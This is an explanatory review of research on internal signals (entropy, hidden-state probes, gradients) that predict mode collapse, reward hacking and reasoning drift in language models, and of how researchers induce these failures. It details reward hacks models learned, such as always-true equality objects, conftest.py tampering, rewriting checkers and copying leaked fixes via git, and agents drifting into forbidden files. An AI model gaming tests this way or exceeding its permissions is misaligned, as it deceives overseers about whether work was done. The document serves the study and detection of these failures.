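# Predictive internal signals of mode collapse, reward hacking and reasoning drift in language models

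## The three failures and what counts as a predictive internal signal

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks that software can score. This second stage, called post-training, makes the model a usable assistant, but it can also introduce or worsen several failures.

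In mode collapse, a model's outputs narrow to a few forms. In reward hacking, the model earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. In reasoning drift, a chain of reasoning or an agent's course of action moves away from the correct answer or the assigned goal. The text often looks fine throughout, so reading it is a poor way to detect these failures. Researchers have therefore started to induce them on purpose, usually in a small open-weight model, and check whether any of the values the network computes internally change early enough to serve as a warning. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026.

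### Mode collapse

A model shows mode collapse when its outputs concentrate on a few forms although many good ones exist. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from four developers for a story in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, giving each model five wordings of the request 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 26.5% the name Elias, and 88.3% at least one of just 11 words. Human fiction does not explain this repetition, since "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

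Any one of these stories would pass a quality check. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that during training the reward keeps rising and individual outputs keep scoring well, because the narrowing appears only when the outputs are considered together.

The narrowing also shows up in smaller tasks, where it is easier to measure. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. They also measured how far answers from OLMo-2, a model family whose post-training stages are all public, strayed from the distribution the prompt requested, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over the three later stages.

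How much mode collapse a study finds depends on how it measures collapse. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. The earlier work treated a similarity score above 0.8 as convergence, but 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. Pairs from the earlier work did so two to three times as often, so the effect may be real but smaller than it first appeared.

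### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers would like to reward the task itself but can reward only what they can measure. The imperfect score used in training is the proxy reward, and the fuller score that measures the intended task is the gold reward. A model is reward hacking when it does well on the proxy reward but fails on the gold reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists "specification gaming" and "reward overoptimization" among the related terms.

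Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against an incomplete set of automatic tests. One exploit that emerged, AlwaysEqual, returns an object whose equality check is always true. A test that compares this object with the correct sorted list passes even though the program hasn't sorted anything. The researchers count an answer as a hack when it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the gold tests. The hack rate is the share of answers that meet both conditions.

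Anyone who reads the code can spot AlwaysEqual, but other hacks leave little evidence in the text. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) put the correct answers to mathematics problems into the prompts, disguised as problem numbers. In one case the model wrote a plausible derivation ending in the leaked answer, 6, but without the leak it answered 5. To label such cases, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and counted a hack if the model was right with the true leak and wrong with the false one.

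### Reasoning drift

Reasoning drift has no settled definition, and the name covers at least two different things.

One form of reasoning drift is the loss of a correct answer. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and may settle on several candidate answers along the way. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) define "answer drift" as a case where the last candidate is wrong and at least one earlier candidate is right. This is uncommon. For *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) sampled 2,936 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In 100 of them (3.4%), the model held a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens and finished with a wrong one. The paper distinguishes the chance that the current answer is correct from the chance that the final one will be.

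The other kind of drift is the loss of a goal. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They give the example of a coding agent that has permission to change certain files but gradually starts changing files in forbidden directories. Their experiments use a simulated fund manager, instructed for instance to minimise emissions while stakeholders send messages pressing for profit.

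Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, score the same simulation at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in goal-aligned stocks − money in misaligned stocks) / total budget

so that an 80/20 split gives 0.2 and a complete reversal gives 1. Under pressure alone, every model they tested except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero for 30 steps. When other models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several carried on in its direction.

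Other papers use the term differently. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), on fact-checking, "reasoning drift" means fixing on an aspect of a claim that is not central to its truth. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) studies "thinking drift", in which a model that locates objects in images puts the box in the right place but names the wrong object. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes reasoning that gradually drops the constraints in the original prompt, which is somewhere between the lost answer and the lost goal. Showing that a detector works for one kind of drift does not show that it works for the others, which is easy to miss because they are all called drift.

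### How training changes the model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Updating billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments freeze them and train a small add-on called an adapter. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds BA, the product of two thin matrices, to a weight matrix W. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it holds about a million numbers, while an adapter with an inner width of 8 holds 16,384.

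For reinforcement learning, many of the experiments use GRPO, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first answer gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first answer and lowers the probability of those in the other three. If the one passing program is an AlwaysEqual hack, the hack gets the +1.73. If all four answers earn the same reward, none differs from the mean and the group provides no training signal.

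Standard GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response. As Lee and colleagues note, it therefore penalizes all of a chain that reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one, including the good reasoning at the start. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division by the standard deviation, which biases training according to question difficulty.

### Where researchers read the signals

The most accessible place is the output, where the model produces its next-token probabilities. The standard summary is entropy, which measures how spread out they are:

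H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For four candidate tokens:

- probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 give H = 1.39 nats;
- probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give H = 0.17 nats.

A fair draw from the numbers 1 to 100 has an entropy of 4.61 nats. If 78% of draws land on 42, the entropy is at most about 1.54 nats, however the other 22% are distributed. Low entropy is suspicious when many continuations would be acceptable, but a model completing "2 + 2 =" should be nearly certain.

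Hidden states come from further inside the network, which processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds one vector of activations for each token. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector, so a 500-token answer produces about 14,000 vectors. Researchers can look for one property in a single vector, or summarise the geometry of many vectors at once, for example by their effective rank, the number of directions they span in practice.

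A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, does the second job. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Beigi and colleagues used a similar method. They showed the model a fixed program, asked for an assessment, and recorded the hidden state just before the assessment began. They averaged the states that preceded assessments with clear reasoning about exploits, subtracted the average for assessments with none, and measured hidden states along the resulting direction. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not whether the model uses it.

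Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The researcher then has to work out what each feature represents, typically by looking at the texts that activate it.

The usual score for probes and other detectors is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random failing case above a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The exploit-reasoning direction reached 0.85 on examples not used to construct it, and two related directions reached 0.86 and 0.90. These are good scores, but AUROC does not account for how rare the failure is. If 34 of 1,000 reasoning chains lose a correct answer, roughly the rate above, a detector that catches 90% of them and flags 10% of the sound ones raises about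 31 true alarms and 97 false ones.

The third place to look for a signal is the weights. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters and deliberately degraded the arithmetic in its attention computation. They tracked how the attention weights changed over a window of steps. In one run, the pattern of changes departed from its healthy baseline about 4,000 steps before the loss (the training error) began to rise. This was a single run, and an arithmetic fault is not one of the three failures, but the result shows that weights can show signs of a problem while the ordinary training curves are still improving.

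The fourth place is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training would make to each weight. Wang and colleagues, who disguised answers as problem numbers, built their detector, GRIFT, on gradients. They insert LoRA adapters at five layers, compute the gradient that would make a given answer more likely, compress it to a short vector, and sort the vectors into two clusters. A judge then inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one holds the hacks. Gradients can also describe a whole training run. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech language models, an effective dimension computed from five sampled gradients rose quickly to nearly 5 in successful runs and stayed there. In failed runs, it stayed low for long periods or kept fluctuating.

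Jang and colleagues could read GPT-4o's top 20 token probabilities through its public interface, but reading hidden states, weights or gradients requires access to the model itself. This partly explains why most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models.

### Two time scales

Some signals change across checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Researchers run each checkpoint on the same inputs to predict how the model will turn out. If the signal is good, a developer can halt the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint or repair the reward. Other signals change across tokens while a fixed model writes one answer. Researchers use these to predict what the answer will contain, so that a developer can stop the model, sample again or call in a person. For agents, it is more natural to track signals across actions than across tokens.

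Some quantities can be used on both scales. Entropy, for example, can be averaged over many prompts at each checkpoint to describe a training run, or measured at each token to describe a single answer. Success on one scale does not guarantee success on the other. A checkpoint score may predict that a quarter of next week's answers will be reward hacks without identifying which ones. A measure computed from weights alone cannot track changes within an answer, because the weights stay fixed while the model writes.

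### Detection, prediction and cause

A detector, such as GRIFT, finds a failure that is already present. On mathematics problems, GRIFT identified hacks from the earliest checkpoints, well before hacking became the dominant behaviour around step 20. This is useful, but it is detection rather than forecasting because each answer GRIFT scores is already complete.

A predictive signal must appear before the failure. To measure how long before, researchers have to define the failure's onset, the point at which a measure of the failure first passes a stated threshold and stays above it. Beigi and colleagues place onset at the first checkpoint where the hack rate reaches 0.25 at two evaluations in a row, which was around step 164 in their main runs. Their warning score passed 0.35 near step 124, giving a lead time of about 40 steps.

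That number depends on a threshold of 0.35, which was chosen by looking at the curves, although the same ordering reportedly holds at nearby values. The score also comes from other models grading the model's answers to questions, so it is not strictly an internal measure. The hidden-state directions moved slightly earlier still, with exploit reasoning readable at about step 96, but those directions were built from the checkpoint at step 200, after onset. Someone monitoring the run live would not have had them, and would have needed directions from an earlier run that still worked on the new one.

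To count as predictive, an internal signal must also give warning earlier than simpler measures do. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, ran a strict test of this on Qwen3-0.6B. He trained three healthy runs for 300 steps, then split each into a healthy branch and three branches with different kinds of damage, such as training repeatedly on the same eight examples. A set of hidden-state measures raised an alarm in all nine damaged branches within 10 to 60 steps. The model's error on held-out text raised an alarm at least as early in eight of the nine, and the hidden-state measures led by 10 steps in the ninth. When Wang set the thresholds for each run using only the other two, the hidden-state monitor also raised false alarms on all three healthy branches. The damage was general degradation rather than one of the three failures, but any claim of early warning should likewise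 be supported by a lead over the best simple measure and a false-alarm count from healthy runs not used for tuning.

A signal can correlate with a failure without causing it, since many quantities rise together during training. Testing for cause requires altering the signal and checking whether the failure changes. Jang and colleagues did something similar with weights. They took the difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version and added it back in varying amounts. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the requested distribution was 0.20 with none of the difference, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 1.25 times as much, while the probability of the favourite answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) edits weights to reduce collapse. On a word-association task, the share of output taken up by each model's ten favourite words fell by 10.2 percentage points from 25.5%.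 Both results link collapse to the weights, but neither isolates a particular warning signal as the cause.

Beigi and colleagues came closer by removing their three directions from the hidden states as the model worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, while coding accuracy measured without the exploitable tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But programs that passed the proxy tests and only some of the gold tests also became rarer, and ordinary failures rose, so the model did not simply return to honest solutions. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions play a causal part in how the model responds to an evaluator, but they do not present removing them as a clean fix.

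## How researchers bring about each failure on purpose

To measure how well a signal predicts a failure, researchers must know when the failure began and have comparable runs where it never occurred. Ordinary training rarely provides either. A developer who finds a reward hack in a finished model usually can't tell when it began and has no matching run without the loophole. Researchers therefore cause the failure themselves by planting a loophole, overtraining the model or putting it under pressure, and they record what happens. Ideally, they then repeat the run with the cause removed.

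The comparison run matters because internal measures also change in healthy training. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tracks the TRACE score, which rises as a model needs less of its reasoning to get the reward. In one GRPO run, the score rose sharply once the model began to exploit a loophole. It fell in the comparison run, where the model did not hack. Without that comparison, a researcher would probably have assumed that the score stays flat in healthy training.

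### Coding problems with a test harness that can be fooled

Most reward-hacking experiments use programming problems. A test harness runs the model's code and reports which tests it passes, so an experimenter can train the model on a harness with a hole in it and use a complete harness for the gold reward. Beigi and colleagues left three holes in the training harness. AlwaysEqual uses one, another lets the program quit early with a code that signals success, and the third lets it add a settings file, conftest.py, that interferes with the testing software. The prompt contains only the problem statement, so the model has to find the holes itself.

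The same kinds of exploit work in a public environment from the UK AI Security Institute, based on one that MacDiarmid and colleagues described in 2025. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a version whose instructions describe the loopholes and tell the model not to exploit them. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost never hacked at first. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the released checkpoint hacked 24 of 64 test problems. Researchers can test a detector on the models from before and after training, but showing when hacking began requires records of the steps in between. Ustaomeroglu and Qu recorded those steps when they reran the training with three random seeds.

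In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on problems from the programming site LeetCode. In one of their two environments, the prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will check the solution but doesn't include its code, so the model can write its own version that always passes. In the other, the prompt includes some of the tests, so the model can hard-code the expected outputs. They date onset to the first step where at least half the sampled answers are hacks, while Beigi and colleagues use a threshold of a quarter, held for two evaluations. A higher threshold dates onset later and so gives a signal a longer lead, which means lead times from the two studies are not comparable.

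*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler setting, in which the model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The problem is in one file and the checker in another, and the model can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the checker so that it always returns True. Researchers can label exactly whether the model solved the problem by evaluating its expression against the original numbers, so they don't need a judge.

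### The reachability condition

A model may never exploit a flaw that researchers leave in the harness. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only if the model already produces it some of the time, which is called the reachability condition. If no sampled answer contains the exploit, no answer earns the extra reward, so training cannot reinforce it.

Suppose a model writes the exploit with probability p. A group of G answers contains at least one with probability

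1 − (1 − p)^G

If each answer has a 1% chance of hacking, the chance that at least one answer in the group hacks is 15% for a group of 16 and 47% for a group of 64. If one answer hacks and all the others earn zero, the GRPO formula gives the hack an advantage of √(G − 1), where G is the group size. This is 3.9 for 16 answers and 7.9 for 64, so a rare hack is strongly reinforced when it does appear. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per prompt can make hacking start earlier.

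Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how much the starting frequency matters. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each 100-step run.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
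| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The smallest percentages are probably rough, because all six match whole counts out of 640 stories, which would put "Tuesday" in just one story. Still, the experiment shows that even a very rare exploit can take over. A pre-training check may miss such an exploit simply because it is too rare.

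A model also learns an exploit faster when it earns little reward from doing the task honestly. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded a model for using the word "silver" and for following a list of explicit writing rules. When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any of the visible reward for following them, which it almost never managed, "silver" reached half the outputs in 38 steps. With seven rules and credit for each one, it took 77 steps. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, encouraged the hack because it put a good score on the rules out of reach. An experimenter who wants hacking to emerge can therefore choose problems the model mostly fails.

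Deng and colleagues found, however, that a model with a higher initial hack rate could take longer to reach onset, and that the order of the problems and the learning rate also affected the timing. Onset also varies greatly by chance. When they used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset of five more runs of the same recipe, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average, so a single run is weak evidence about when a failure normally starts.

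Reinforcement learning sometimes produces little hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, which models can deduce from hints in the problem descriptions. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Part of the small rise in apparent hacking was actually honest code with bugs that weak tests had let through. Similarly, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

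### Teaching the hack by example

Researchers can get around the reachability condition by showing the model examples of hacks. Taylor and colleagues (2025) published a dataset of such examples, School of Reward Hacks, in which the answers to harmless everyday tasks exploit weaknesses in how the tasks are graded. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, mixed it with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They trained adapters for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% hacks.

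This method needs few resources, and the experimenter controls the share of hacks in the training data. But the adapters at the two extremes were trained on different datasets, which may differ in subject and style as well as in honesty. Wilhelm and colleagues trained their detector to distinguish the hidden states of those two adapters, so it could have learned to recognise School of Reward Hacks material in general. A score that rises with the share of hacks does not rule this out, because exposure to the rest of that dataset's characteristics rises too. Their comparison of the detector's scores with GPT-4o's judgements of the actual answers is more informative.

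Khalifa and colleagues found their examples of reward hacking by accident. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini for 16,000 worked solutions for training smaller models and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. Fewer than 200 of those, about 1.2%, were cheats. After fine-tuning on this data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero and finished above 96%. Neither model learned to hack without the cheats in its training data. Llama 3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero even after the same fine-tuning.

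To check that the share of hacks was responsible, the researchers built sets of 2,000 examples each and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the clean solutions with hacks. In all three small models they tried, the 5% version was the slowest to start hacking.

If researchers induce a failure too strongly, they leave nothing to predict. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning reliably made hacking worse, raising the share of hacked answers from 56.2% to 97.8%, with an increase in all five seeds. But more than half the answers were hacks before the first training step, so the runs had no healthy period in which a warning could appear.

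EleutherAI also switched to fine-tuning on examples after its reinforcement learning runs failed. It trained models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. When it did not, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited less than 5%. Examples can thus teach a model how to hack without giving it much tendency to do so.

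### Seeded and emergent hacks

Here, a hack is seeded if the model learned it from examples and emergent if the model found it through reinforcement learning without them. The two kinds can produce quite different behavior, so their internal signals may differ too. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a seeded 7-billion-parameter model hacked almost entirely by rewriting the checker, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered hacking on its own always changed the target. The researchers conclude that the examples taught a specific method as well as a willingness to cheat. That seems likely, but the difference in model size could also explain the result.

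The seeded models learned something broader than the trick they had seen. On HumanEval, a different set of coding problems, they hard-coded the answers to visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those tests, a monitor flagged 3% as hacks for the original model and 38% after reinforcement learning.

Khalifa and colleagues criticise the School of Reward Hacks as unrealistic because most of its demonstrations are deliberately chosen hacks. They argue that no real training set would look like that, whereas a few cheats from a stronger model could easily slip into one. This is a fair point, and it means that seeded hacks are not always more artificial than emergent ones. A hack that emerges in an environment whose instructions list the loopholes is arguably less natural than one learned from cheats that entered the training data by accident.

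The most realistic cases are unplanned. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents in its early training runs earned reward by finding reference solutions left in their environments. On one task, an agent used the version-control command `git show` to retrieve the real fix from the project's history, and on another, it copied the missing function from a leftover build folder. The researchers removed the leaks. Such cases show that the problem is real, but they are of little use for measuring lead time because no one was recording a chosen signal before the hacking began.

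Researchers can make reward hacking emerge on purpose, but it takes a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for 325 runs, or about 28 GPU hours per run, with models of at most 4 billion parameters. Prime Intellect got a planted keyword, "silver", to take over in half an hour for $0.64, but including a word is a much simpler behavior than deceiving a test harness.

### Recipes for mode collapse

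Researchers can narrow a model's outputs by fine-tuning it for too long on the same examples. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 coding problems and saved it at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO on each copy, with three seeds.

Before GRPO, longer fine-tuning raised the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 15.1% to 18.7%. During GRPO, though, the copy with the least fine-tuning reached a best score of 0.806 for solving a problem at least once in ten attempts, while the copy with the most reached 0.481. A larger sample after training showed a much smaller gap, 0.597 against 0.553, so the apparent damage depends on when and how one measures it.

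The reachability condition explains part of this, since it applies to honest answers too. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all eight answers in a group earn the same reward with probability

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

This exceeds one half when p drops below 8.3%, and most groups then provide no training signal. In one seed, the most heavily fine-tuned copy fell to 2% by step 200, where about 85% of groups provide no signal. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B started at 35% to 41% and did not collapse after the same range of fine-tuning, so the recipe does not work on every model.

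Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, usually by subtracting a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward. This divergence measures how far the new token probabilities are from the old ones. A weak penalty gives the outputs more room to narrow, and Aphale and Liu set β to zero. But adding a penalty did not fix their most heavily fine-tuned copy, so its absence was probably not the main cause. A penalty that keeps a model close to an already narrow starting point would not be expected to widen its outputs.

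Another method is to train a model repeatedly on its own output. In *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026), each generation of a small model learns largely from stories written by the previous one. All five runs collapsed. Zhang dates the visible collapse to the point when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts real text, rises above five times its previous minimum and stays above that level. This measures general damage rather than a lack of variety, so it is only indirect evidence of mode collapse.

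The median onset of collapse was generation 6. The mixing ratio for synthetic text was about 0.89 in the collapsing runs, and none collapsed when Zhang fixed it at 0.5 or 0.27. He repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters. By generation 10, its perplexity had reached 208, compared with 29.7 in a run that mixed in 10% real text. Entropy also fell below half its starting value for a while in the run with real text, so researchers need to test warning signals on runs that recover.

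### Recipes for reasoning drift

Reasoning models tend to carry on after they have reached an answer, so experimenters often don't need to make them do so. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) let each model finish its chain of thought and then cut the text after every step. At each cut, they added a sentence saying that the answer had suddenly become clear, which forced the model to give one. The first cut that produces the right answer shows when that answer became available. If the full chain ends with a wrong answer, the model lost the right one after that cut.

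This happened in 3.9% to 7.8% of questions about diagrams, depending on the model, and in up to 23.3% on a harder mathematics benchmark. But a chain with 40 steps gives the model 41 chances to be right, counting the cut before any reasoning, and on a multiple-choice question some of the correct answers will be lucky. Luck should help less on questions without answer options, yet losses were more common there, at 24% against 11%. This suggests that luck doesn't explain all the losses, but it doesn't show that the model had settled on the answer. Many of the first correct answers came with no reasoning at all, and might be better described as good guesses than as conclusions that the model later abandoned.

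To make a model drift from its goal, researchers give it a long agent task with steady pressure, such as Arike and colleagues' simulated fund manager task. Capable models are hard to make fail this way because pressure alone caused few of those that Menon and colleagues tested to drift. Letting a model take over from an agent that has already drifted is close to seeding the failure, because the model starts with an example of drift.

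Researchers can run a similar test in conversations by giving the model a standing instruction, such as never to use contractions, followed by many turns of requests that tempt it to break that instruction. A program can find the model's first contraction and so identify the exact turn where it failed. The pressure has to be moderate so that the model follows the instruction throughout some conversations, which researchers can then compare with the failures.

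### Which recipes have matched controls

A matched control should share everything with the failing run except the cause of the failure. Few comparisons manage this fully.

| Failure | Work | Comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Beigi and colleagues | Same training with the exploits closed | Little besides the available reward |
| Reward hacking | Khalifa and colleagues | Hacks removed from the examples before the same reinforcement learning | Slightly fewer examples |
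| Reward hacking | Wilhelm and colleagues | Adapter trained only on ordinary instructions | Subject and style of the data |
| Reward hacking | Ustaomeroglu and Qu | The model before reinforcement learning | All other effects of 360 training steps |
| Mode collapse | Aphale and Liu | Fewer passes through the same examples | Skill at the start of GRPO |
| Mode collapse | Zhang | A lower share of synthetic text | More real text |
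| Reasoning drift | Caldarella and colleagues | Chains that keep the right answer | The questions, which may be easier |

Beigi and colleagues also copied one checkpoint at about step 180 and continued training the copies under different rewards. The copies had the same weights and earlier training examples, so any later difference must come from the new reward or from chance. The hack rate was already about 40% at the split, so researchers can use the branches to study how hacking changes or fades, but to test early warning they would need to split the run before hacking began.

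Khalifa and colleagues' cleaned data is the best control for a seeded hack. With the cheats removed, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. Reasoning drift has no control as good. Chains that lose the answer probably come from harder questions, so a signal that only tracks difficulty would separate them from chains that keep it. Researchers could remove this problem by sampling many chains for the same question and comparing those that keep the answer with those that lose it.

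## Entropy signals before mode collapse in training

Entropy is a natural first signal to try for mode collapse, since a model's answers vary little when it puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step. Tracking entropy also takes little extra compute because the training software already calculates the probabilities.

Most reports describe entropy falling during training. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies of GRPO-style training consistently find that entropy drops quickly. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.) In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) define entropy collapse as a decline rapid enough to limit exploration, the model's tendency to try different answers. But some training runs fail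 while entropy rises, and in others entropy stays high while the model's reasoning stops depending on the question.

### The loop that lowers entropy

The model samples a group of answers to a prompt, and training makes the tokens in the successful ones more likely. Most of those tokens were already likely, so the probabilities become more concentrated. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. As the probabilities concentrate, the answers in the next group are more alike and their rewards differ less often. Once all the rewards in a group are equal, the model stops learning from that prompt.

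*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The answers in each group converged and learning stalled, but the run looked healthy because nothing crashed. Verma treats falling entropy and vanishing reward differences as two measurements of the same failure. That may be right for this run, but reward differences can also vanish without entropy falling. For example, eight different wrong programs can all earn the same reward.

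### When every answer in a group earns the same reward

The earlier formula for a group of eight, p^8 + (1 − p)^8, assumes that each answer succeeds independently with probability p. At p = 0.5, each term is 1/256, so under 1% of groups have equal rewards. The share climbs steeply as the problem gets harder for the model:

| Success rate p | Groups of 8 with no learning signal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
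| 0.187 | 19% |
| 0.083 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 92% |

The formula is symmetric, so success rates of 1% and 99% both leave 92% of groups without a signal. This is a bigger problem at 1%, where the model still has much room to improve, than at 99%, where there is little left to learn.

Larger groups lose their signal less often, but the improvement is gradual. Aphale and Liu calculated that half the groups lose their signal at a success rate of 15.9% for groups of 4, 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. Each doubling of the group size roughly halves this threshold but doubles the number of answers the model has to write.

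The p in the formula is the success rate on a single problem, but researchers usually report an average over many problems. Putting that average into the formula gives the minimum share of groups with no signal. For example, if the model solves every problem 18.7% of the time, 19% of groups have no signal. If it never solves half the problems and solves the rest 37.4% of the time, the average is the same, but about 51% of groups have no signal.

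### What entropy forecast before reinforcement learning began

Aphale and Liu also tested whether entropy can predict this loop before it starts, using five overtrained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and four of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

They measured entropy only at the first token of the answer, averaged over 40 coding problems. This takes one forward pass per problem and generates no text. During GRPO, they repeated the measurement every 10 steps on five problems and kept the lowest value. For Qwen, the initial average was 0.227 nats after one epoch of fine-tuning and 0.120 after 5.8 epochs.

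Across the 15 Qwen runs, copies with lower entropy before GRPO tended to reach a lower best score during it. The Spearman rank correlation, adjusted for differences between seeds, was 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings match. By step 10 of 400, the correlation between entropy and the eventual best score had risen to 0.82. GRPO then widened the entropy gap between copies, with the least fine-tuned copy losing 37% of its step-10 entropy by the end and the most fine-tuned losing 78%.

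Entropy did help predict how a run would turn out, but simpler facts predicted it at least as well. The success rate before GRPO had a correlation of −0.75 with the outcome, so the copies that looked best beforehand tended to do worst. The number of passes through the fine-tuning data, which a developer knows without measuring anything, ranked the five average outcomes perfectly. Entropy did not, because the copy with 3.8 passes had higher average entropy than those with 1.9 and 2.9 but did worse than both.

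Aphale and Liu also defined two entropy alarms. The first goes off if entropy before GRPO is below 0.18 nats, and the second if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. They chose the thresholds using the same Qwen runs. In their example seed, neither alarm flagged the copy with 3.8 passes, which had the second-worst average outcome. The first alarm did flag the copy with 1.9 passes, which was the best of the five in the larger test after training.

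The second alarm also comes rather late, at step 150. The most heavily fine-tuned copy had reached its best score at step 50 and was already well into its decline. Stopping at step 150 would still save 62.5% of the run's compute.

The first alarm gave the right result for DeepSeek on average, since all four copies stayed above 0.18 nats and improved slightly. But the most heavily fine-tuned copy averaged only 0.185, and the spread reported for its three seeds means that at least one was below the threshold. That copy also had lower entropy than Qwen's least fine-tuned copy, which got worse. The starting success rate explains the difference between the models better than entropy does. DeepSeek's rates were much higher, and at those rates, by the formula, at most about 3% of groups lack a signal.

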